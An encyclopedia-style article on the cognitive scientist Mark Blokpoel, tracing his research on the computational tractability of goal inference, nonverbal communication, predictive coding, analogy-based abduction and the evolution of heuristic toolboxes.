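# Mark Blokpoel: education, research and teaching in computational cognitive science

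## Computer science training and the first research on goal inference, to 2010

Mark Blokpoel is an assistant professor of artificial intelligence at Radboud University in Nijmegen, the Netherlands, and a member of its Donders Institute for Brain, Cognition and Behaviour. Blokpoel works in computational cognitive science, which describes mental abilities as computations, and studies whether a mind with limited time and memory could carry out the computations that theories of human thought propose. Most of the theories Blokpoel studies concern how people understand one another. Blokpoel's university staff page lists three research themes: inference in communication, formal theory and meta-methodology (roughly, research on how scientists build theories).

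Blokpoel completed a master's degree in 2010 and a PhD in 2015, both at Radboud, and was a postdoctoral researcher there before taking up the assistant professorship. The dates come from the curriculum vitae of Iris van Rooij, the cognitive scientist who supervised the master's, doctoral and postdoctoral work. The *Mark Blokpoel* page on dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists a 2019 book, *Cognition and Intractability*, which Blokpoel and van Rooij wrote with Johan Kwisthout and Todd Wareham.

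### From computer science to the study of the mind

Blokpoel (2010) described the master's thesis *How Action Understanding can be Rational, Bayesian and Tractable*, dated 14 May 2010, as the end of a study in computer science and the beginning of one in cognitive science. Blokpoel had turned to cognitive science about a year earlier, in van Rooij's course Cognition & Complexity, which applies methods from computer science to the speed of human thought. Blokpoel left the course asking, "How is it possible that humans can quickly understand each other?" Any action has a vast number of possible explanations, yet people settle on one in a fraction of a second.

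Theo van der Weide, from Radboud's computing institute, and van Rooij, from the Donders Institute, supervised the thesis. Van Rooij had studied experimental psychology in Nijmegen and completed a PhD in cognitive psychology at the University of Victoria in Canada in 2003, with a dissertation on complexity theory in psychology. Van Rooij returned to Nijmegen as an assistant professor in 2007 and began teaching Cognition & Complexity in 2009, so Blokpoel took the course in its first year.

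Johan Kwisthout, a co-author of the papers that followed, worked as a software engineer until 2005, received a PhD in computer science from Utrecht University in 2009 and then spent two years as a postdoctoral researcher at Radboud University's computing institute, according to his *Personal Information* page at Radboud. His dissertation dealt with the computational complexity of probabilistic networks, the mathematics that the goal-inference work needed.

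### Levels of explanation, and what makes a theory tractable

The vision scientist David Marr proposed in 1982 that a full explanation of a mental capacity says what the capacity computes, by what steps, and in what physical material. Van Rooij and Baggio (2021), in *Theory Before the Test*, explain these three levels with multiplication. At the computational level, multiplication is a function that takes two numbers, a and b, and returns ab. At the algorithmic level, the steps can differ. One person multiplies digit by digit and adds up the partial products, as children learn to do at school, while another adds the same number repeatedly. Both get the same answer, but only the second person needs twice as long for 24 × N as for 12 × N. The implementational level concerns whatever carries out the steps, such as brain tissue or a chip.

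Blokpoel's early work stays almost entirely at the computational level. Although speed depends on the steps used to compute a function, computer scientists can sometimes prove that no sequence of steps computes a particular function quickly. A computational-level theory that proposes such a function cannot explain a fast human ability, whatever psychologists later discover about algorithms or brains.

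A function is tractable, in the usual sense, if some method computes it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size n, such as n². Exponential growth is a different matter. A method that checks every subset of 100 items has to go through 2^100 of them, about 1.3 × 10^30. Zeppi and Blokpoel (2017), in *Mindshaping the world can make mindreading tractable*, compared the two kinds of growth in running times, which work out at a hundredth of a millisecond per step:

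| Input size n | Time for n² steps | Time for 2^n steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 millisecond | 10 milliseconds |
| 20 | 4 milliseconds | 10.5 seconds |
| 50 | 25 milliseconds | 130,312 days |
| 100 | 0.1 seconds | 4 × 10^17 years |

A computer a million times faster would still need 4 × 10^11 years for the last entry.

To show that a function is intractable, researchers usually show that it is NP-hard. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some method solves in polynomial time. NP is the class of problems for which a method can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one seems to take much longer. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as everything in NP, so it is intractable if P and NP differ, which nobody has proved. Maier (2026), in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*, wrote on 25 November 2026 that the question had been open since 1971 and that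 most researchers believe the classes differ. Three days later, The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) still described it as unsolved, while Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, reported talk of unpublished AI results. The intractability results in this line of work therefore still depend on P and NP being different, as they did in 2010.

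Parameterized complexity theory, which Rod Downey and Michael Fellows developed in the 1990s, can help identify what makes a problem hard, which a proof of NP-hardness does not do. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable for a feature of its input, the parameter k, if some method solves it in at most f(k) × n^c steps, where n is the input size, c is a constant and f can be any function, however fast it grows. For example, a method that needs 2^k × n steps takes 3,200 steps when k = 5 and n = 100, compared with 1.3 × 10^30 for checking all subsets. Doubling n only doubles the number of steps, but raising k from 5 to 30 increases it to more than 100 billion. Because the exponential growth depends only on k, the method remains practical for large inputs as long as k is small.

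### Goal inference as inverse planning

Blokpoel's thesis opens with a mother who hears her son's stomach rumble. She watches him search the kitchen, discard a sour apple, then find and eat a candy bar, and concludes that he was hungry and wanted something sweet. This is goal inference, which means working out what someone wants from their observed actions.

The psychologists Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum had proposed a precise theory of this ability, Bayesian inverse planning. An observer assumes that people tend to choose actions that serve their goals. That assumption, with some knowledge of the world, gives the probability of an action for any given goal. Bayes' rule then turns the probability around:

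Pr(goal | action, environment) ∝ Pr(action | goal, environment) × Pr(goal | environment)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The last factor is how likely the goal was before the observer saw anything. The inferred goal is the one that makes the product largest. Baker and colleagues tested the theory by showing people an agent moving through a simple maze with three possible destinations and asking which one it was heading for. Their model tracked people's judgements as they shifted along the route.

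They used three versions of the model. In the first, the agent has one fixed goal. In the second, the goal can change, as when somebody looks in the fridge, apparently to cook, then puts on a coat and leaves, apparently to eat out. In the third, the agent has subgoals, such as finding a bowl and a spoon, that serve a larger goal, such as cooking dinner.

Blokpoel showed that all three are tractable. Each version is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows between variables represent probabilistic dependence. The task is to find the most probable values of the goal variables given the observed states and actions. Known algorithms do this in time exponential only in the network's treewidth, a measure of how far it is from being a simple branching tree. Blokpoel calculated that the treewidths are at most 3, 4 and 5, however long the observation lasts.

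The trouble is that these versions owe their tractability to the simplicity of the maze task. None of them lets an agent pursue two goals at once, as the boy in the kitchen does. One could treat every combination of goals as a single big goal, but 20 yes-or-no goals already make more than a million combinations. Blokpoel therefore defined a more general model, Multiple Goals Bayesian Inverse Planning, as a function:

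- Input: a Bayesian network that links several goal variables to a series of states and actions, with the observed values of those states and actions.
- Output: the most probable combination of values for all the goal variables together.

### The hardness result

Blokpoel proved that the general model is NP-hard by showing that any instance of 3SAT, a known hard problem, can be rewritten as a goal inference problem. An instance of 3SAT is a list of conditions on true-or-false variables. Each condition is an "or" of at most three parts, for example "G1 is true, or G2 is false, or G3 is false", and the question is whether any setting of the variables meets every condition. In the rewritten problem, each variable becomes a goal that the agent may or may not have, and each condition becomes an action that the agent performs exactly when the goals meet that condition. The observer sees the agent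 perform all the actions. Any combination of goals that breaks a condition has probability zero, so a fast method for finding the most probable combination would also be a fast method for 3SAT.

Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Goldstein had argued in 2008 that models of cognition must be tractable in the real world, and that this rules out inference in Bayesian networks, even approximate inference. Blokpoel agreed that models must be tractable, but not that Bayesian inference had to be abandoned. A function that is intractable over all possible inputs may be tractable over the inputs that people actually meet, and the task is to find out what is special about those inputs.

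The more common defence of Bayesian models was that people only approximate the best answer. Blokpoel gave two reasons not to rely on this. First, Abdelbar and Hedetniemi had proved in 1998 that approximating the most probable explanation in a Bayesian network is also intractable. Second, if people do compute an approximation, then that approximation is the better theory of what they do, so researchers should write it down and test whether it is tractable.

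### Which constraints help

Blokpoel took several features of the input that might plausibly drive the difficulty and tested them as parameters. Most of them turned out not to help:

- Few observations. The proof packs the whole 3SAT list into one action that depends on all the goals at once. (This needs a compact description of that dependence, since a full table would have a row for every combination of goals.)
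- Many observations. It seems natural that more evidence should make the inference easier, but one can pad any hard case with extra actions that carry no information about the goals.
- Few possible values for each state, action or goal. The 3SAT disguise uses only "true" and "false", so the problem is already hard with two.

Two features did help. The first is the number of goals that the observer thinks the agent may be pursuing at once. The treewidth of the network grows with that number, so it stays low when there are only a few goals. The second is 1 − p, where p is the probability of the best explanation. In Blokpoel's worked example, "a little hungry and craving something sweet" has probability 0.6 and its closest rival 0.3, so 1 − p is 0.4. When p is high, few rivals can have a substantial probability, because the probabilities of all the combinations add up to 1.

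Blokpoel, Kwisthout, van der Weide and van Rooij (2010) presented these results at the Cognitive Science Society's annual conference in a paper with the same title as the thesis, *How Action Understanding can be Rational, Bayesian and Tractable*. The proofs they supplied with it match those in the thesis almost line by line, but differ in one important assumption, that every variable has a limited number of possible values. In the thesis, Blokpoel had stated that a small number of goals is enough however many values each goal can take.

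That was too strong, as the team's later analysis showed. Blokpoel, Wareham and colleagues, in *A computational-level explanation of the speed of goal inference*, returned to the model in the *Journal of Mathematical Psychology* in 2013, now with the computer scientist Todd Wareham among the authors. Zeppi and Blokpoel later summarised what that paper proved about combinations of constraints:

| What stays small | Result |
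|---|---|
| Number of observed actions, options per action, number of goals | Still intractable |
| Number of observed actions, options per action, values per goal | Still intractable |
| Number of goals, values per goal | Tractable |
| Distance from certainty (1 − p), values per goal | Tractable |

Both positive results need the number of values per goal to be small, because the number of combinations grows quickly with it. Five goals with two values each allow 32 combinations, while five goals with 100 values each allow 10 billion. As of 2017, no result showed whether 1 − p alone would be enough, though Zeppi and Blokpoel thought it prudent to assume that it would not.

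### When people should be fast

The thesis reports no experiment, but its mathematical results about the model lead to testable predictions. If people infer goals as the model describes, they should be quick and accurate when an agent pursues few goals or when its actions point clearly to one combination of goals. They should slow down or make mistakes when the agent pursues many goals and its actions are ambiguous. Blokpoel suggested testing this with tasks like the maze experiments, varying how ambiguous the goals are and measuring how long people take. The 2013 results add that, for people to be quick and accurate in either of the first two cases, they must also be choosing among only a few values for each goal.

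The prediction of failure is the less secure of the two predictions, because NP-hardness means only that no method is fast on every input. Many inputs with numerous, ambiguous goals could still be easy. Blokpoel acknowledged that if people stayed fast and accurate with both constraints lifted, either the inverse-planning model would be wrong or some constraint that nobody had yet analysed would be keeping the inference tractable.

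The condition on values per goal raises its own difficulty, because a person could want almost anything. Something must narrow the candidates to a few before the inference starts. Zeppi and Blokpoel found no established cultural mechanism that would do this, and they noted that a mental process that picked out the relevant candidates would have to solve the problem of relevance, a notoriously hard problem in cognitive science.

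## Doctoral research on human communication, 2010 to 2015

After the master's thesis, Blokpoel moved from studying actions that only reveal a goal to studying actions that people perform to tell somebody something. Van Rooij and three others supervised this work, which led to the PhD in 2015. Ivan Toni, a neuroscientist at the Donders Institute, studied communication through brain recordings. Pim Haselager, also at the Donders Institute, had written *Cognitive Science and Folk Psychology* (1997), which the group cited on why computational theories cope so badly with context. Todd Wareham, at Memorial University of Newfoundland in Canada, had worked with van Rooij to develop the method of searching a hard problem for the features that make it hard.

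In 2010 the Donders Centre for Cognition granted €200,000 for a four-year PhD project, "How movements mean: A computational model of nonverbal communication". Van Rooij was the main applicant and Toni and Haselager the co-applicants, according to van Rooij's curriculum vitae. The project was almost certainly Blokpoel's, because *Deep Analogical Inference as the Origin of Hypotheses* (Blokpoel, Wareham and colleagues, 2018) acknowledges a PhD grant from the centre to the same three people, and the curriculum vitae lists no other grant that fits.

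### Making oneself understood without a code

In a loud pub, a man might see a friend across the crowd form a triangle with her hands, fingertips together, and realise that she is going home. He may never have seen the gesture before, and if so, he cannot have recalled its meaning from memory.

Familiar signs are nearly as ambiguous. A thumbs-up can mean "move up", "let him live" or "OK", and "OK" could in turn mean "OK, let's have dinner" or "OK, it is a deal". Some neuroscientists had argued that understanding is nevertheless easy, because the observer's motor system picks up the intention directly from the movement. Others, such as the linguist Stephen Levinson, had argued that the problem is intractable in principle, since any signal fits an indefinite number of intentions. *Intentional communication*, a 2011 paper by Van Rooij, Kwisthout, Blokpoel and others, rejected both views. It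 argued that people usually understand each other, and quickly, so the difficulty must depend on the situation.

The group used the Tacit Communication Game, which Jan Peter de Ruiter and colleagues had developed, to study how people communicate without a shared code. Two players in separate rooms see the same three-by-three grid. Each controls one token, a circle, rectangle or triangle. Only the sender sees where both tokens must end up and which way they must point. The sender can plan for as long as necessary but has five seconds to move. The receiver watches, then places the other token, and both players learn whether they got it right.

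The sender therefore has to move their own token into place and also show the receiver where the other token goes and which way it points. Suppose the sender's circle belongs in the upper left corner and the receiver's triangle in the lower right, pointing up. The sender can't show the triangle's orientation by turning the circle, because a circle looks the same however it is turned. Instead, the sender might go to the lower right corner, stop there for longer than necessary, step one square up and back, and then travel to the upper left. The pause marks the triangle's square, and the step shows which way it points. Most pairs invented signals of roughly this kind. A few used the back-and-forth step, which the researchers called a wiggle, to show how many quarter turns the receiver's token needed.

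### The complexity of sending and receiving

The group published two complexity analyses in 2011. *The computational costs of recipient design and intention recognition in communication*, with Blokpoel as first author, appeared at the Cognitive Science Society's conference. *Intentional communication* extended the goal-inference model from the master's thesis to two new functions. Both papers distinguish communicative goals, which the sender wants the receiver to recognise, from instrumental goals, which the sender pursues at the same time. For example, a driver who signals to another driver that their lights are off also has the instrumental goal of staying on the road.

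- Receiver. Input: a Bayesian network linking goals, actions and states of the world, with the observed actions and states. Output: the most probable combination of communicative goals.
- Sender. Input: the same kind of network, with the sender's own instrumental and communicative goals. Output: the sequence of actions that best fits the instrumental goals while leading the receiver to infer the right communicative goals.

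The second function contains the first, because a sender has to work out how the receiver would read each candidate sequence. The model includes no further levels of reasoning, unlike some others of the time, in which sender and receiver reason about each other's reasoning without end.

Van Rooij and colleagues proved that both functions are NP-hard. They then tested which features of the situation, if small, would make the functions tractable. A small 1 − p again means that one explanation stands out, so the signal is clear.

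| What stays small | Receiver | Sender |
|---|---|---|
| Communicative goals | Intractable | Intractable |
| 1 − p | Intractable | Intractable |
| Instrumental and communicative goals | Tractable | Intractable |
| Instrumental goals, 1 − p | Tractable | Intractable |
| Actions, instrumental and communicative goals | Tractable | Tractable |
| Actions, instrumental goals, 1 − p | Tractable | Unknown in 2011 |

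A clear signal is not enough for the receiver, who must judge how probable a message is by weighing it against every combination of other things the sender might be trying to do. If the sender does nothing but communicate, the receiver no longer has to consider these combinations, and either a clear signal or a small number of communicative goals is enough.

The sender's task is harder, since the sender also has to search through possible sequences of actions. With four possible moves at each step, ten steps allow about a million sequences, and the sender has to check what the receiver would conclude from each. Keeping the sequence short helps, but this positive result is limited. As van Rooij and colleagues pointed out, when actions and both kinds of goals are all few, the whole input is small, and small problems are expected to be easy. The open case in the last row therefore matters more,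 because a positive answer would show that senders can cope with many communicative goals as long as sequences are short, other aims are few and the signal is clear.

The analysis predicts that effort should rise steeply when a sender has to pursue more instrumental goals while communicating and the receiver knows this. One could test this prediction with the game. The analysis also sharpened a dispute in psychology about how people adapt messages to their audience.

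### Rules of thumb or perspective taking?

Recipient design means shaping a message to suit its particular recipient. If a stranger with a foreign accent asks Ann the way to a supermarket, she may choose simpler words. The traditional view is that she does this by perspective taking, inferring from the accent that the stranger may not know rare English words. Several psychologists had objected that this takes too much computation for everyday talk, and proposed that people rely on heuristics, simple rules that respond to a cue. Ann would hear the accent, class the stranger as a tourist and speak as she always does to tourists, without considering what this one knows.

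In *Recipient design in human communication* (2012), Blokpoel, van Kesteren and colleagues looked for adaptations that simple rules could not explain. Blokpoel and van Rooij jointly supervised the second author, Marlieke van Kesteren, as a master's student. The team reanalysed games that Arjen Stolk and colleagues had recorded for a brain study. Twenty-six pairs of players, aged 18 to 40, had each played 80 rounds of increasing difficulty, swapping roles after every round. Two pairs were excluded because of technical problems and a third because it performed exceptionally poorly. The remaining 23 pairs got 72% of rounds right on average, with scores from 31 to 75 out of 80.

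To see what senders changed after a receiver's mistake, the researchers compared each sender's movement with the same person's previous turn as sender, two rounds earlier. The first measure was the longest pause on the receiver's goal square, divided by the average time on other squares. The second was the average time that the token spent on the neighbouring square during a wiggle. The researchers expressed the change in each measure as the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the two turns, so +1 means a doubling and −1 a halving.

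| Receiver's earlier mistake | Change in pause | Change in time on neighbouring square |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong square | +0.17 (37 rounds, p = 0.04) | −0.07 (19 rounds, p = 0.57) |
| Wrong orientation | −0.02 (69 rounds, p = 0.67) | +0.04 (39 rounds, p = 0.27) |
| Both wrong | +0.10 (41 rounds, p = 0.37) | −0.13 (25 rounds, p = 0.03) |

After the receiver chose a wrong square, senders paused about 12% longer on the right one. A rule such as "wrong square, so pause longer" would explain this, but it should also apply when both the square and the orientation were wrong, and in those rounds the increase was not significant. Senders instead wiggled faster, spending about 9% less time on the neighbouring square. Blokpoel and colleagues inspected these rounds and found that the receiver had typically mistaken the far end of the wiggle for the goal square. Seen from there, the wiggle pointed the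 opposite way, so the receiver got the orientation wrong too. Spending less time at the far end addresses this specific misunderstanding.

Blokpoel and colleagues also argued against defending the heuristic account with a finer rule: pause longer if the square was wrong and the orientation was right. They replied that rules for arbitrary combinations of cues lose the computational ease that made heuristics attractive, because the number of cue combinations grows as fast as the number of goal combinations. A mind would need to store a rule for each combination or take a very long time to find the right one. They concluded that senders take the receiver's perspective, and that people must therefore have some efficient way of doing so.

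The reply about combinations is strong, but the data are too weak to support the conclusion. The median increase in pausing was nearly the same after a wrong square (0.17) as after a double mistake (0.14), and the researchers tested each change against zero but not against the other. They also ran six tests, and neither of the significant results would survive a standard correction for that number, which would lower the threshold to about 0.008. Nor did they expect the faster wiggle. They set out to test whether senders would slow down after orientation errors, and the explanation based on the confused squares came afterwards. It is a good explanation, but it needs a new experiment with the effect predicted in advance.

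*Sources of variability in human communicative skills*, another study with the game, listed the result among the evidence that players consider each other's mental states. It also acknowledged that the game lacks the continuous feedback of face-to-face conversation. More recent work has reopened the question of how much perspective taking the game requires. In *Expectation violations as an effective alternative to complex mentalizing in novel communication*, 40 people played as receivers with four simulated senders. Three senders modelled the other player's mind at different depths, while the fourth used a simpler model based on surprise. The researchers concluded that using surprise was an effective alternative to complex reasoning about the other player's mind. A pause works as a signal partly because it is an unusual way to move across a board, and a sender could use that without a detailed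 theory of what the receiver believes.

### What the brain studies add

*Neural mechanisms of communicative innovation*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2013, is based on brain recordings from the same games. Stolk was the first author and Blokpoel the fifth of eight. One player in each pair sat in a magnetoencephalography (MEG) scanner, which measures the magnetic fields produced by brain activity. The pairs also did a comparable control task that did not depend on communication. Because players swapped roles, the researchers could observe the same brain both creating and interpreting signals.

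Reviewing the evidence later, Stolk and colleagues concluded that senders and receivers use the same computational procedures in the same neural tissue, over periods that do not follow the timing of individual signals. This fits the 2011 Sender function, in which planning a message includes working out the receiver's inference, but does not prove it. Noordzij and colleagues had found in 2009 that the right posterior superior temporal sulcus was active in senders as they planned and in receivers as they watched. Blokpoel and colleagues had noted in the recipient-design paper that this overlap could also come from concepts that both players have in mind, whether or not either is simulating the other.

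According to hierarchical predictive coding, a popular theory, the brain models the causes of its input at several levels. Each level predicts the activity of the level below, and prediction errors travel back up to correct the models. The philosopher Andy Clark had praised the theory for making Bayesian inference tractable. In *When Can Predictive Brains be Truly Bayesian?*, Blokpoel, Kwisthout and van Rooij (2012) argued that it had not yet made such inference tractable.

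Their argument concerns the step in which a level receives input u and has to find the most probable cause, the value v that maximises Pr(v | u; θ), where θ stands for the model's current settings. This is the same kind of problem as finding the most probable combination of goals, and it is intractable for arbitrary causal models, even approximately. So either the brain's inference is not really Bayesian, or it is not tractable, or the brain's causal models have some special structure.

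If the brain's models were very simple, quick methods might give the right answer, but predictive coding might then be limited to low-level perception. Blokpoel and colleagues discussed an example from the predictive-coding literature, in which an observer sees a man grasp a scalpel and has to decide whether he is Dr Jekyll, who heals, or Mr Hyde, who hurts. The original version linked each identity directly to an intention. In a realistic case, the answer could depend on the place, the patient's health and the man's mood, all of which affect one another, and adding more levels to the model does not generally separate these factors into simple parts. Quick methods can then settle on an explanation far from the best one. They thought that the brain's models were probably of intermediate complexity, and that defenders of the theory had to explain what kept them that way.

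Critics still object that Bayesian inference would take too many resources. *The myth of the Bayesian brain* makes this objection on biological grounds, noting that the brain already uses about 20% of the body's energy with 2% of its mass. Blokpoel's version concerns the function being computed and applies to any hardware, so it is harder to answer by proposing a more efficient brain.

### New signals by analogy

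The models described so far all choose the best explanation from a given set, but the observer in the pub example is not given a set that includes "she is going home". Philosophers distinguish inference to the best explanation, which selects a hypothesis, from abduction proper, which produces the hypotheses. Blokpoel's next theory concerned abduction proper.

The idea that players of the game give movements meaning through analogy existed in the group before the doctoral project. *Making Meaningful Movements*, a Radboud student thesis, attributes it to a model architecture that van Rooij and colleagues developed in 2009. Blokpoel, Wareham, Toni and van Rooij presented *Modeling the genesis of a novel communicative system* at the 2013 Cognitive Science Society conference. Two years later, Blokpoel, Wareham and colleagues (2015) announced a plan in *Bridging the communicative gap between robots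 and humans, by analogy* to give a robot this ability to use analogy and see whether people understood the gestures it made up. De Ruiter, who had led the development of the game, was a co-author. The full theory was published in the *Journal of Problem Solving* in 2018.

It builds on structure-mapping theory, which the psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed in 1983. In this theory, knowledge consists of objects and the relations between them. Suppose someone knows that Mary kicked a ball and that she was playing soccer, then sees James kick a tin can. The relation "kicked" matches, so Mary corresponds to James and the ball to the can, although the objects differ. Each item may correspond to only one other, and if a relation matches, the things it relates must correspond too. The observer can then apply what else they know about Mary to James, and conclude that he is pretending to play soccer.

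Blokpoel's addition was to let such steps follow one another. In the talk abstract *Understanding by analogy*, Blokpoel explained the gesture for going home as a chain:

1. The shape of the hands is analogous to a roof.
2. A roof is analogous to a house.
3. A house is analogous to a home.

"Home" thus becomes a candidate meaning, even if the observer has never seen the gesture before. The function in the 2018 paper takes the evidence and all of a person's knowledge as input. It redescribes the evidence and each piece of knowledge in every way that chains of analogies allow, then returns every match between evidence and knowledge as a candidate hypothesis.

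This explains how a new meaning can arise and why any knowledge may turn out to be relevant, and it ties each candidate meaning to what the observer saw. For example, someone whose friend likes role-playing games might think of a wizard's pointed hat and take the gesture as an invitation to play. Blokpoel and colleagues also claimed that the explanation is psychologically realistic, because many experiments support structure-mapping theory. Those experiments support the individual steps but do not show that people chain many of them together when they interpret a gesture.

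The theory can generate a very large number of candidate hypotheses. If every description led to five others, ten steps would produce nearly 10 million, and the theory sets no limit on the number of steps. The candidates include "beak", "ship" and "space shuttle", and a separate inference still has to select "home". The theory therefore explains where hypotheses come from but may make it harder to choose among them.

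Blokpoel and colleagues conceded that their theory was not yet tractable, but argued that it could still become so despite the huge number of candidate hypotheses. A computer can sort a list of 20 items almost instantly, even though they have more than 2 × 10^18 possible orders, because it doesn't have to go through them all. A mind could likewise generate and select hypotheses together without listing the whole set. This would work only if the candidates had some structure that a search could use, and in their 2018 paper the researchers left finding that structure to later research.

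## Postdoctoral research and the book with van Rooij, Kwisthout and Wareham, 2015 to 2022

After the PhD, Blokpoel stayed in van Rooij's group at the Donders Institute as a postdoc in Language in Interaction, a Dutch research consortium. According to the Computational Cognitive Science group's web page, Blokpoel wanted to explain, for example, how people can understand a foreigner who does not speak their language but uses new gestures.

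The post probably belonged to the project "Creating a shared cognitive space". According to van Rooij's curriculum vitae, the consortium gave the project about €1,000,000 for two PhD students and two postdocs, with Toni as main applicant. Seven of the eight applicants later published with Blokpoel on the CABB dataset (listed in dblp), a 2022 collection of recorded interactions for studying behaviour and the brain. *Ambiguity helps higher-order pragmatic reasoners communicate*, a conference talk by Blokpoel, Dingemanse and colleagues (2018), had 20 authors.

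Blokpoel, van Rooij, Toni and the linguist Mark Dingemanse supervised Laura van de Braak's PhD research on how people resolve misunderstandings. Blokpoel and Marieke Woensdregt, a postdoc who models the evolution of language, supervised Jacqueline van Arkel, a master's student from the University of Groningen, in a research project on what happens when a listener says "Huh?". Blokpoel and van Rooij also supervised another master's student, Stefano Gentili, according to van Rooij's curriculum vitae.

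### From a tutorial to a textbook

Van Rooij, Kwisthout, Blokpoel and Wareham had published together since 2011. On 31 July 2013 they taught a one-day tutorial, "Computational complexity analysis for cognitive scientists", at the Cognitive Science Society's conference in Berlin, with a grant of $1,200. Van Rooij's curriculum vitae lists a planned textbook on the subject, *Intractability and Cognition*, by van Rooij, Kwisthout and Wareham, under contract with Cambridge University Press and due in 2017. The press published it in 2019 as *Cognition and Intractability*, with Blokpoel added as second author.

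The book teaches people who build models of the mind to use classical and parameterized complexity analysis, the methods behind the results on goal inference. Hardness proofs translate one problem into another, and it is easy to get the direction wrong. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, illustrated the method with a parent who has to schedule meetings, shopping and dental appointments, and a child who colours maps with three crayons so that no two neighbouring areas match. If the parent can easily turn any scheduling task into a map, and the finished colouring back into a schedule, then an easy way to colour maps would also be an easy way to make schedules. Scheduling is NP-hard, so map colouring must be too. Translating maps into scheduling tasks would show only that map colouring is no harder than scheduling.

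### The worst-case objection

A proof that a problem is NP-hard doesn't show how hard it is for the inputs people actually encounter. The philosopher Richard Samuels argued in 2010 that almost any interesting computational problem is intractable in the worst case. If so, the usual criterion of tractability does little more than identify problems of no interest to cognitive science.

In *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox* (2019), Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues replied to this objection and referred readers to the book for a fuller answer. They agreed that the hard inputs might never arise in practice, but argued that theorists should then specify which inputs their theory covers. Excluding the hard inputs gives a narrower theory whose worst case is tractable. Blokpoel's work on goal inference had excluded hard inputs by limiting the number of goals and the number of values per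 goal.

This reply works well when somebody can name the feature that makes everyday inputs easy, but that isn't always possible. Computer programs routinely solve industrial versions of 3SAT with many thousands of variables, and computer scientists only partly understand why those cases are easy. People could likewise make everyday inferences reliably fast for reasons that no short list of parameters captures. A hardness proof would still show that the theory was incomplete, but parameterized analysis might not reveal what was missing.

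### Leaving the hard work to evolution

Another way to fill the gap is to suppose that evolution has already fitted the mind to its surroundings, as three theories of rational behaviour do. Resource-rationality, which Lieder and Griffiths (2019) set out in *Resource-rational analysis*, treats thinking as the best use of limited computational resources. According to the adaptive toolbox theory, which Gigerenzer and others developed, people use a collection of simple heuristics, each suited to particular situations. According to massive modularity, the mind consists entirely of specialised modules, each using only a little of the available information.

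All three make choosing easy, but evolution first has to find good heuristics or modules. Marieke Sweers studied how hard that search is for the adaptive toolbox in her 2015 master's thesis at Radboud. She then worked with Blokpoel, van Rooij, Wareham and the PhD student Maria Otworowska on *Demons of Ecological Rationality* (Otworowska et al., 2018), which proved that the search is intractable.

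Their model describes an environment as a list of situations. In each situation some events are present and others absent, and some actions are satisfactory and others are not. A heuristic is an ordered list of cues, each with an action attached, plus a default action. Someone deciding whether to trust a stranger might check first for a smile, then for some other cue, and act on the first one that applies. A selector of the same form decides which heuristic to use. The model measures a toolbox by its ecological rationality:

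er = (number of situations in which the toolbox selects a satisfactory action) / (total number of situations)

In a toy example with two situations about trusting strangers and two about predicting tennis matches, a toolbox that gets one of each right scores 0.5. Evolution, learning or culture then has to compute this function:

- Input: an environment, a minimum score above zero, and limits on the number and size of the heuristics.
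- Output: a toolbox within those limits that reaches the minimum score, if there is one.

With 10 actions and 40 events there are about 6 × 10^86 possible toolboxes, more than the roughly 10^80 elementary particles in the universe. But as with sorting a list, having many possibilities does not necessarily make the search hard.

Otworowska and colleagues translated a known hard problem, Dominating Set, into the toolbox problem. In one version of Dominating Set, the task is to decide whether k fire stations are enough for a region in which every town must either have a station or border a town that has one. The connection is easiest to see for a single heuristic with k cues that must always be right. Each town becomes a situation in which the right action is to run. Each town also gets an event that occurs in its own situation and in its neighbours' situations. One more situation has no events,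 and the right action there is to stay put. The heuristic can be right in every situation only if the k events it uses as cues cover all the towns, as the fire stations must.

The result holds for any fixed minimum score above zero, provided that P and NP differ. The 2019 paper by Rich and colleagues, which appeared in an issue of the journal *Synthese* in 2021, tested several assumptions that might have made the search tractable. None of them did:

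- A good toolbox certainly exists. Checking a toolbox is quick, so a fast method for finding one whenever it exists would also reveal when there is none. It would therefore solve the original problem.
- The environment changes slowly, by one event, action or situation at a time. If updating the toolbox after each small change were quick, one could build any environment piece by piece and have a toolbox for it at the end.
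- The choices or the tools are very simple. The search remains hard with only two actions, with only one heuristic, or with heuristics that each always select the same action.

The result about slow change is the most surprising, because one would expect evolution to be good at gradual adaptation. A small change in the environment can require reorganising the whole toolbox, and a process that makes only small improvements can get stuck long before it reaches a toolbox that is good enough.

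In the 2020 paper, Rich and colleagues extended the analysis to the other two theories and to classical rationality, on which people choose the action with the highest expected utility:

| Theory | Choosing an action | What evolution has to find | Finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource-rationality | Tractable | Heuristics that balance good choices against the cost of computing them | Intractable |
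| Adaptive toolbox | Tractable | Simple heuristics and a selector that suit the environment | Intractable |
| Massive modularity | Tractable | Specialised modules that work well together | Intractable |
| Classical rationality | Intractable | A general program for finding the best action | Tractable |

Classical rationality is easy to evolve in this sense because its program is short. The program lists every combination of actions and possible situations and picks the action with the highest value. But an organism can't run it in time, so the result gives no reason to think that people are classically rational. It does remove an advantage that the other three theories seemed to have.

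### Could evolution have been lucky?

Rich and colleagues discussed several objections that they expected from defenders of the toolbox theory, including that evolution is random and may have been lucky. They compared this to explaining 100 tails in a row by saying that the coin was fair. Such a run is possible, but an explanation needs a process that tends to produce the outcome. Evolution would also have to be lucky again whenever the environment changed. Randomness also doesn't make the search tractable if P = BPP, another widely held conjecture, which states that randomised methods can't solve more problems in polynomial time than ordinary ones.

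Another objection is that psychologists have already found many heuristics. For instance, people and dogs catch flying objects by running so that the angle of their gaze stays constant, without calculating a trajectory. Rich and colleagues answered that such examples cover a small share of what people do, and that researchers chose both the tasks and the environments. A clever researcher can match a heuristic to an environment, but this does not show that evolution could find a whole toolbox of heuristics.

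They also stressed that the minimum score can be low, so the result does not depend on requiring near-perfect behaviour. But even a low minimum may be demanding. If there are two actions and exactly one is right in each situation, always choosing the one that is right more often scores at least 0.5 with almost no search. With a minimum of 0.5 or less, the problem can therefore be hard only if there are more than two actions or some situations in which no action works. In such an environment, a low score may be close to the best that any toolbox could achieve.

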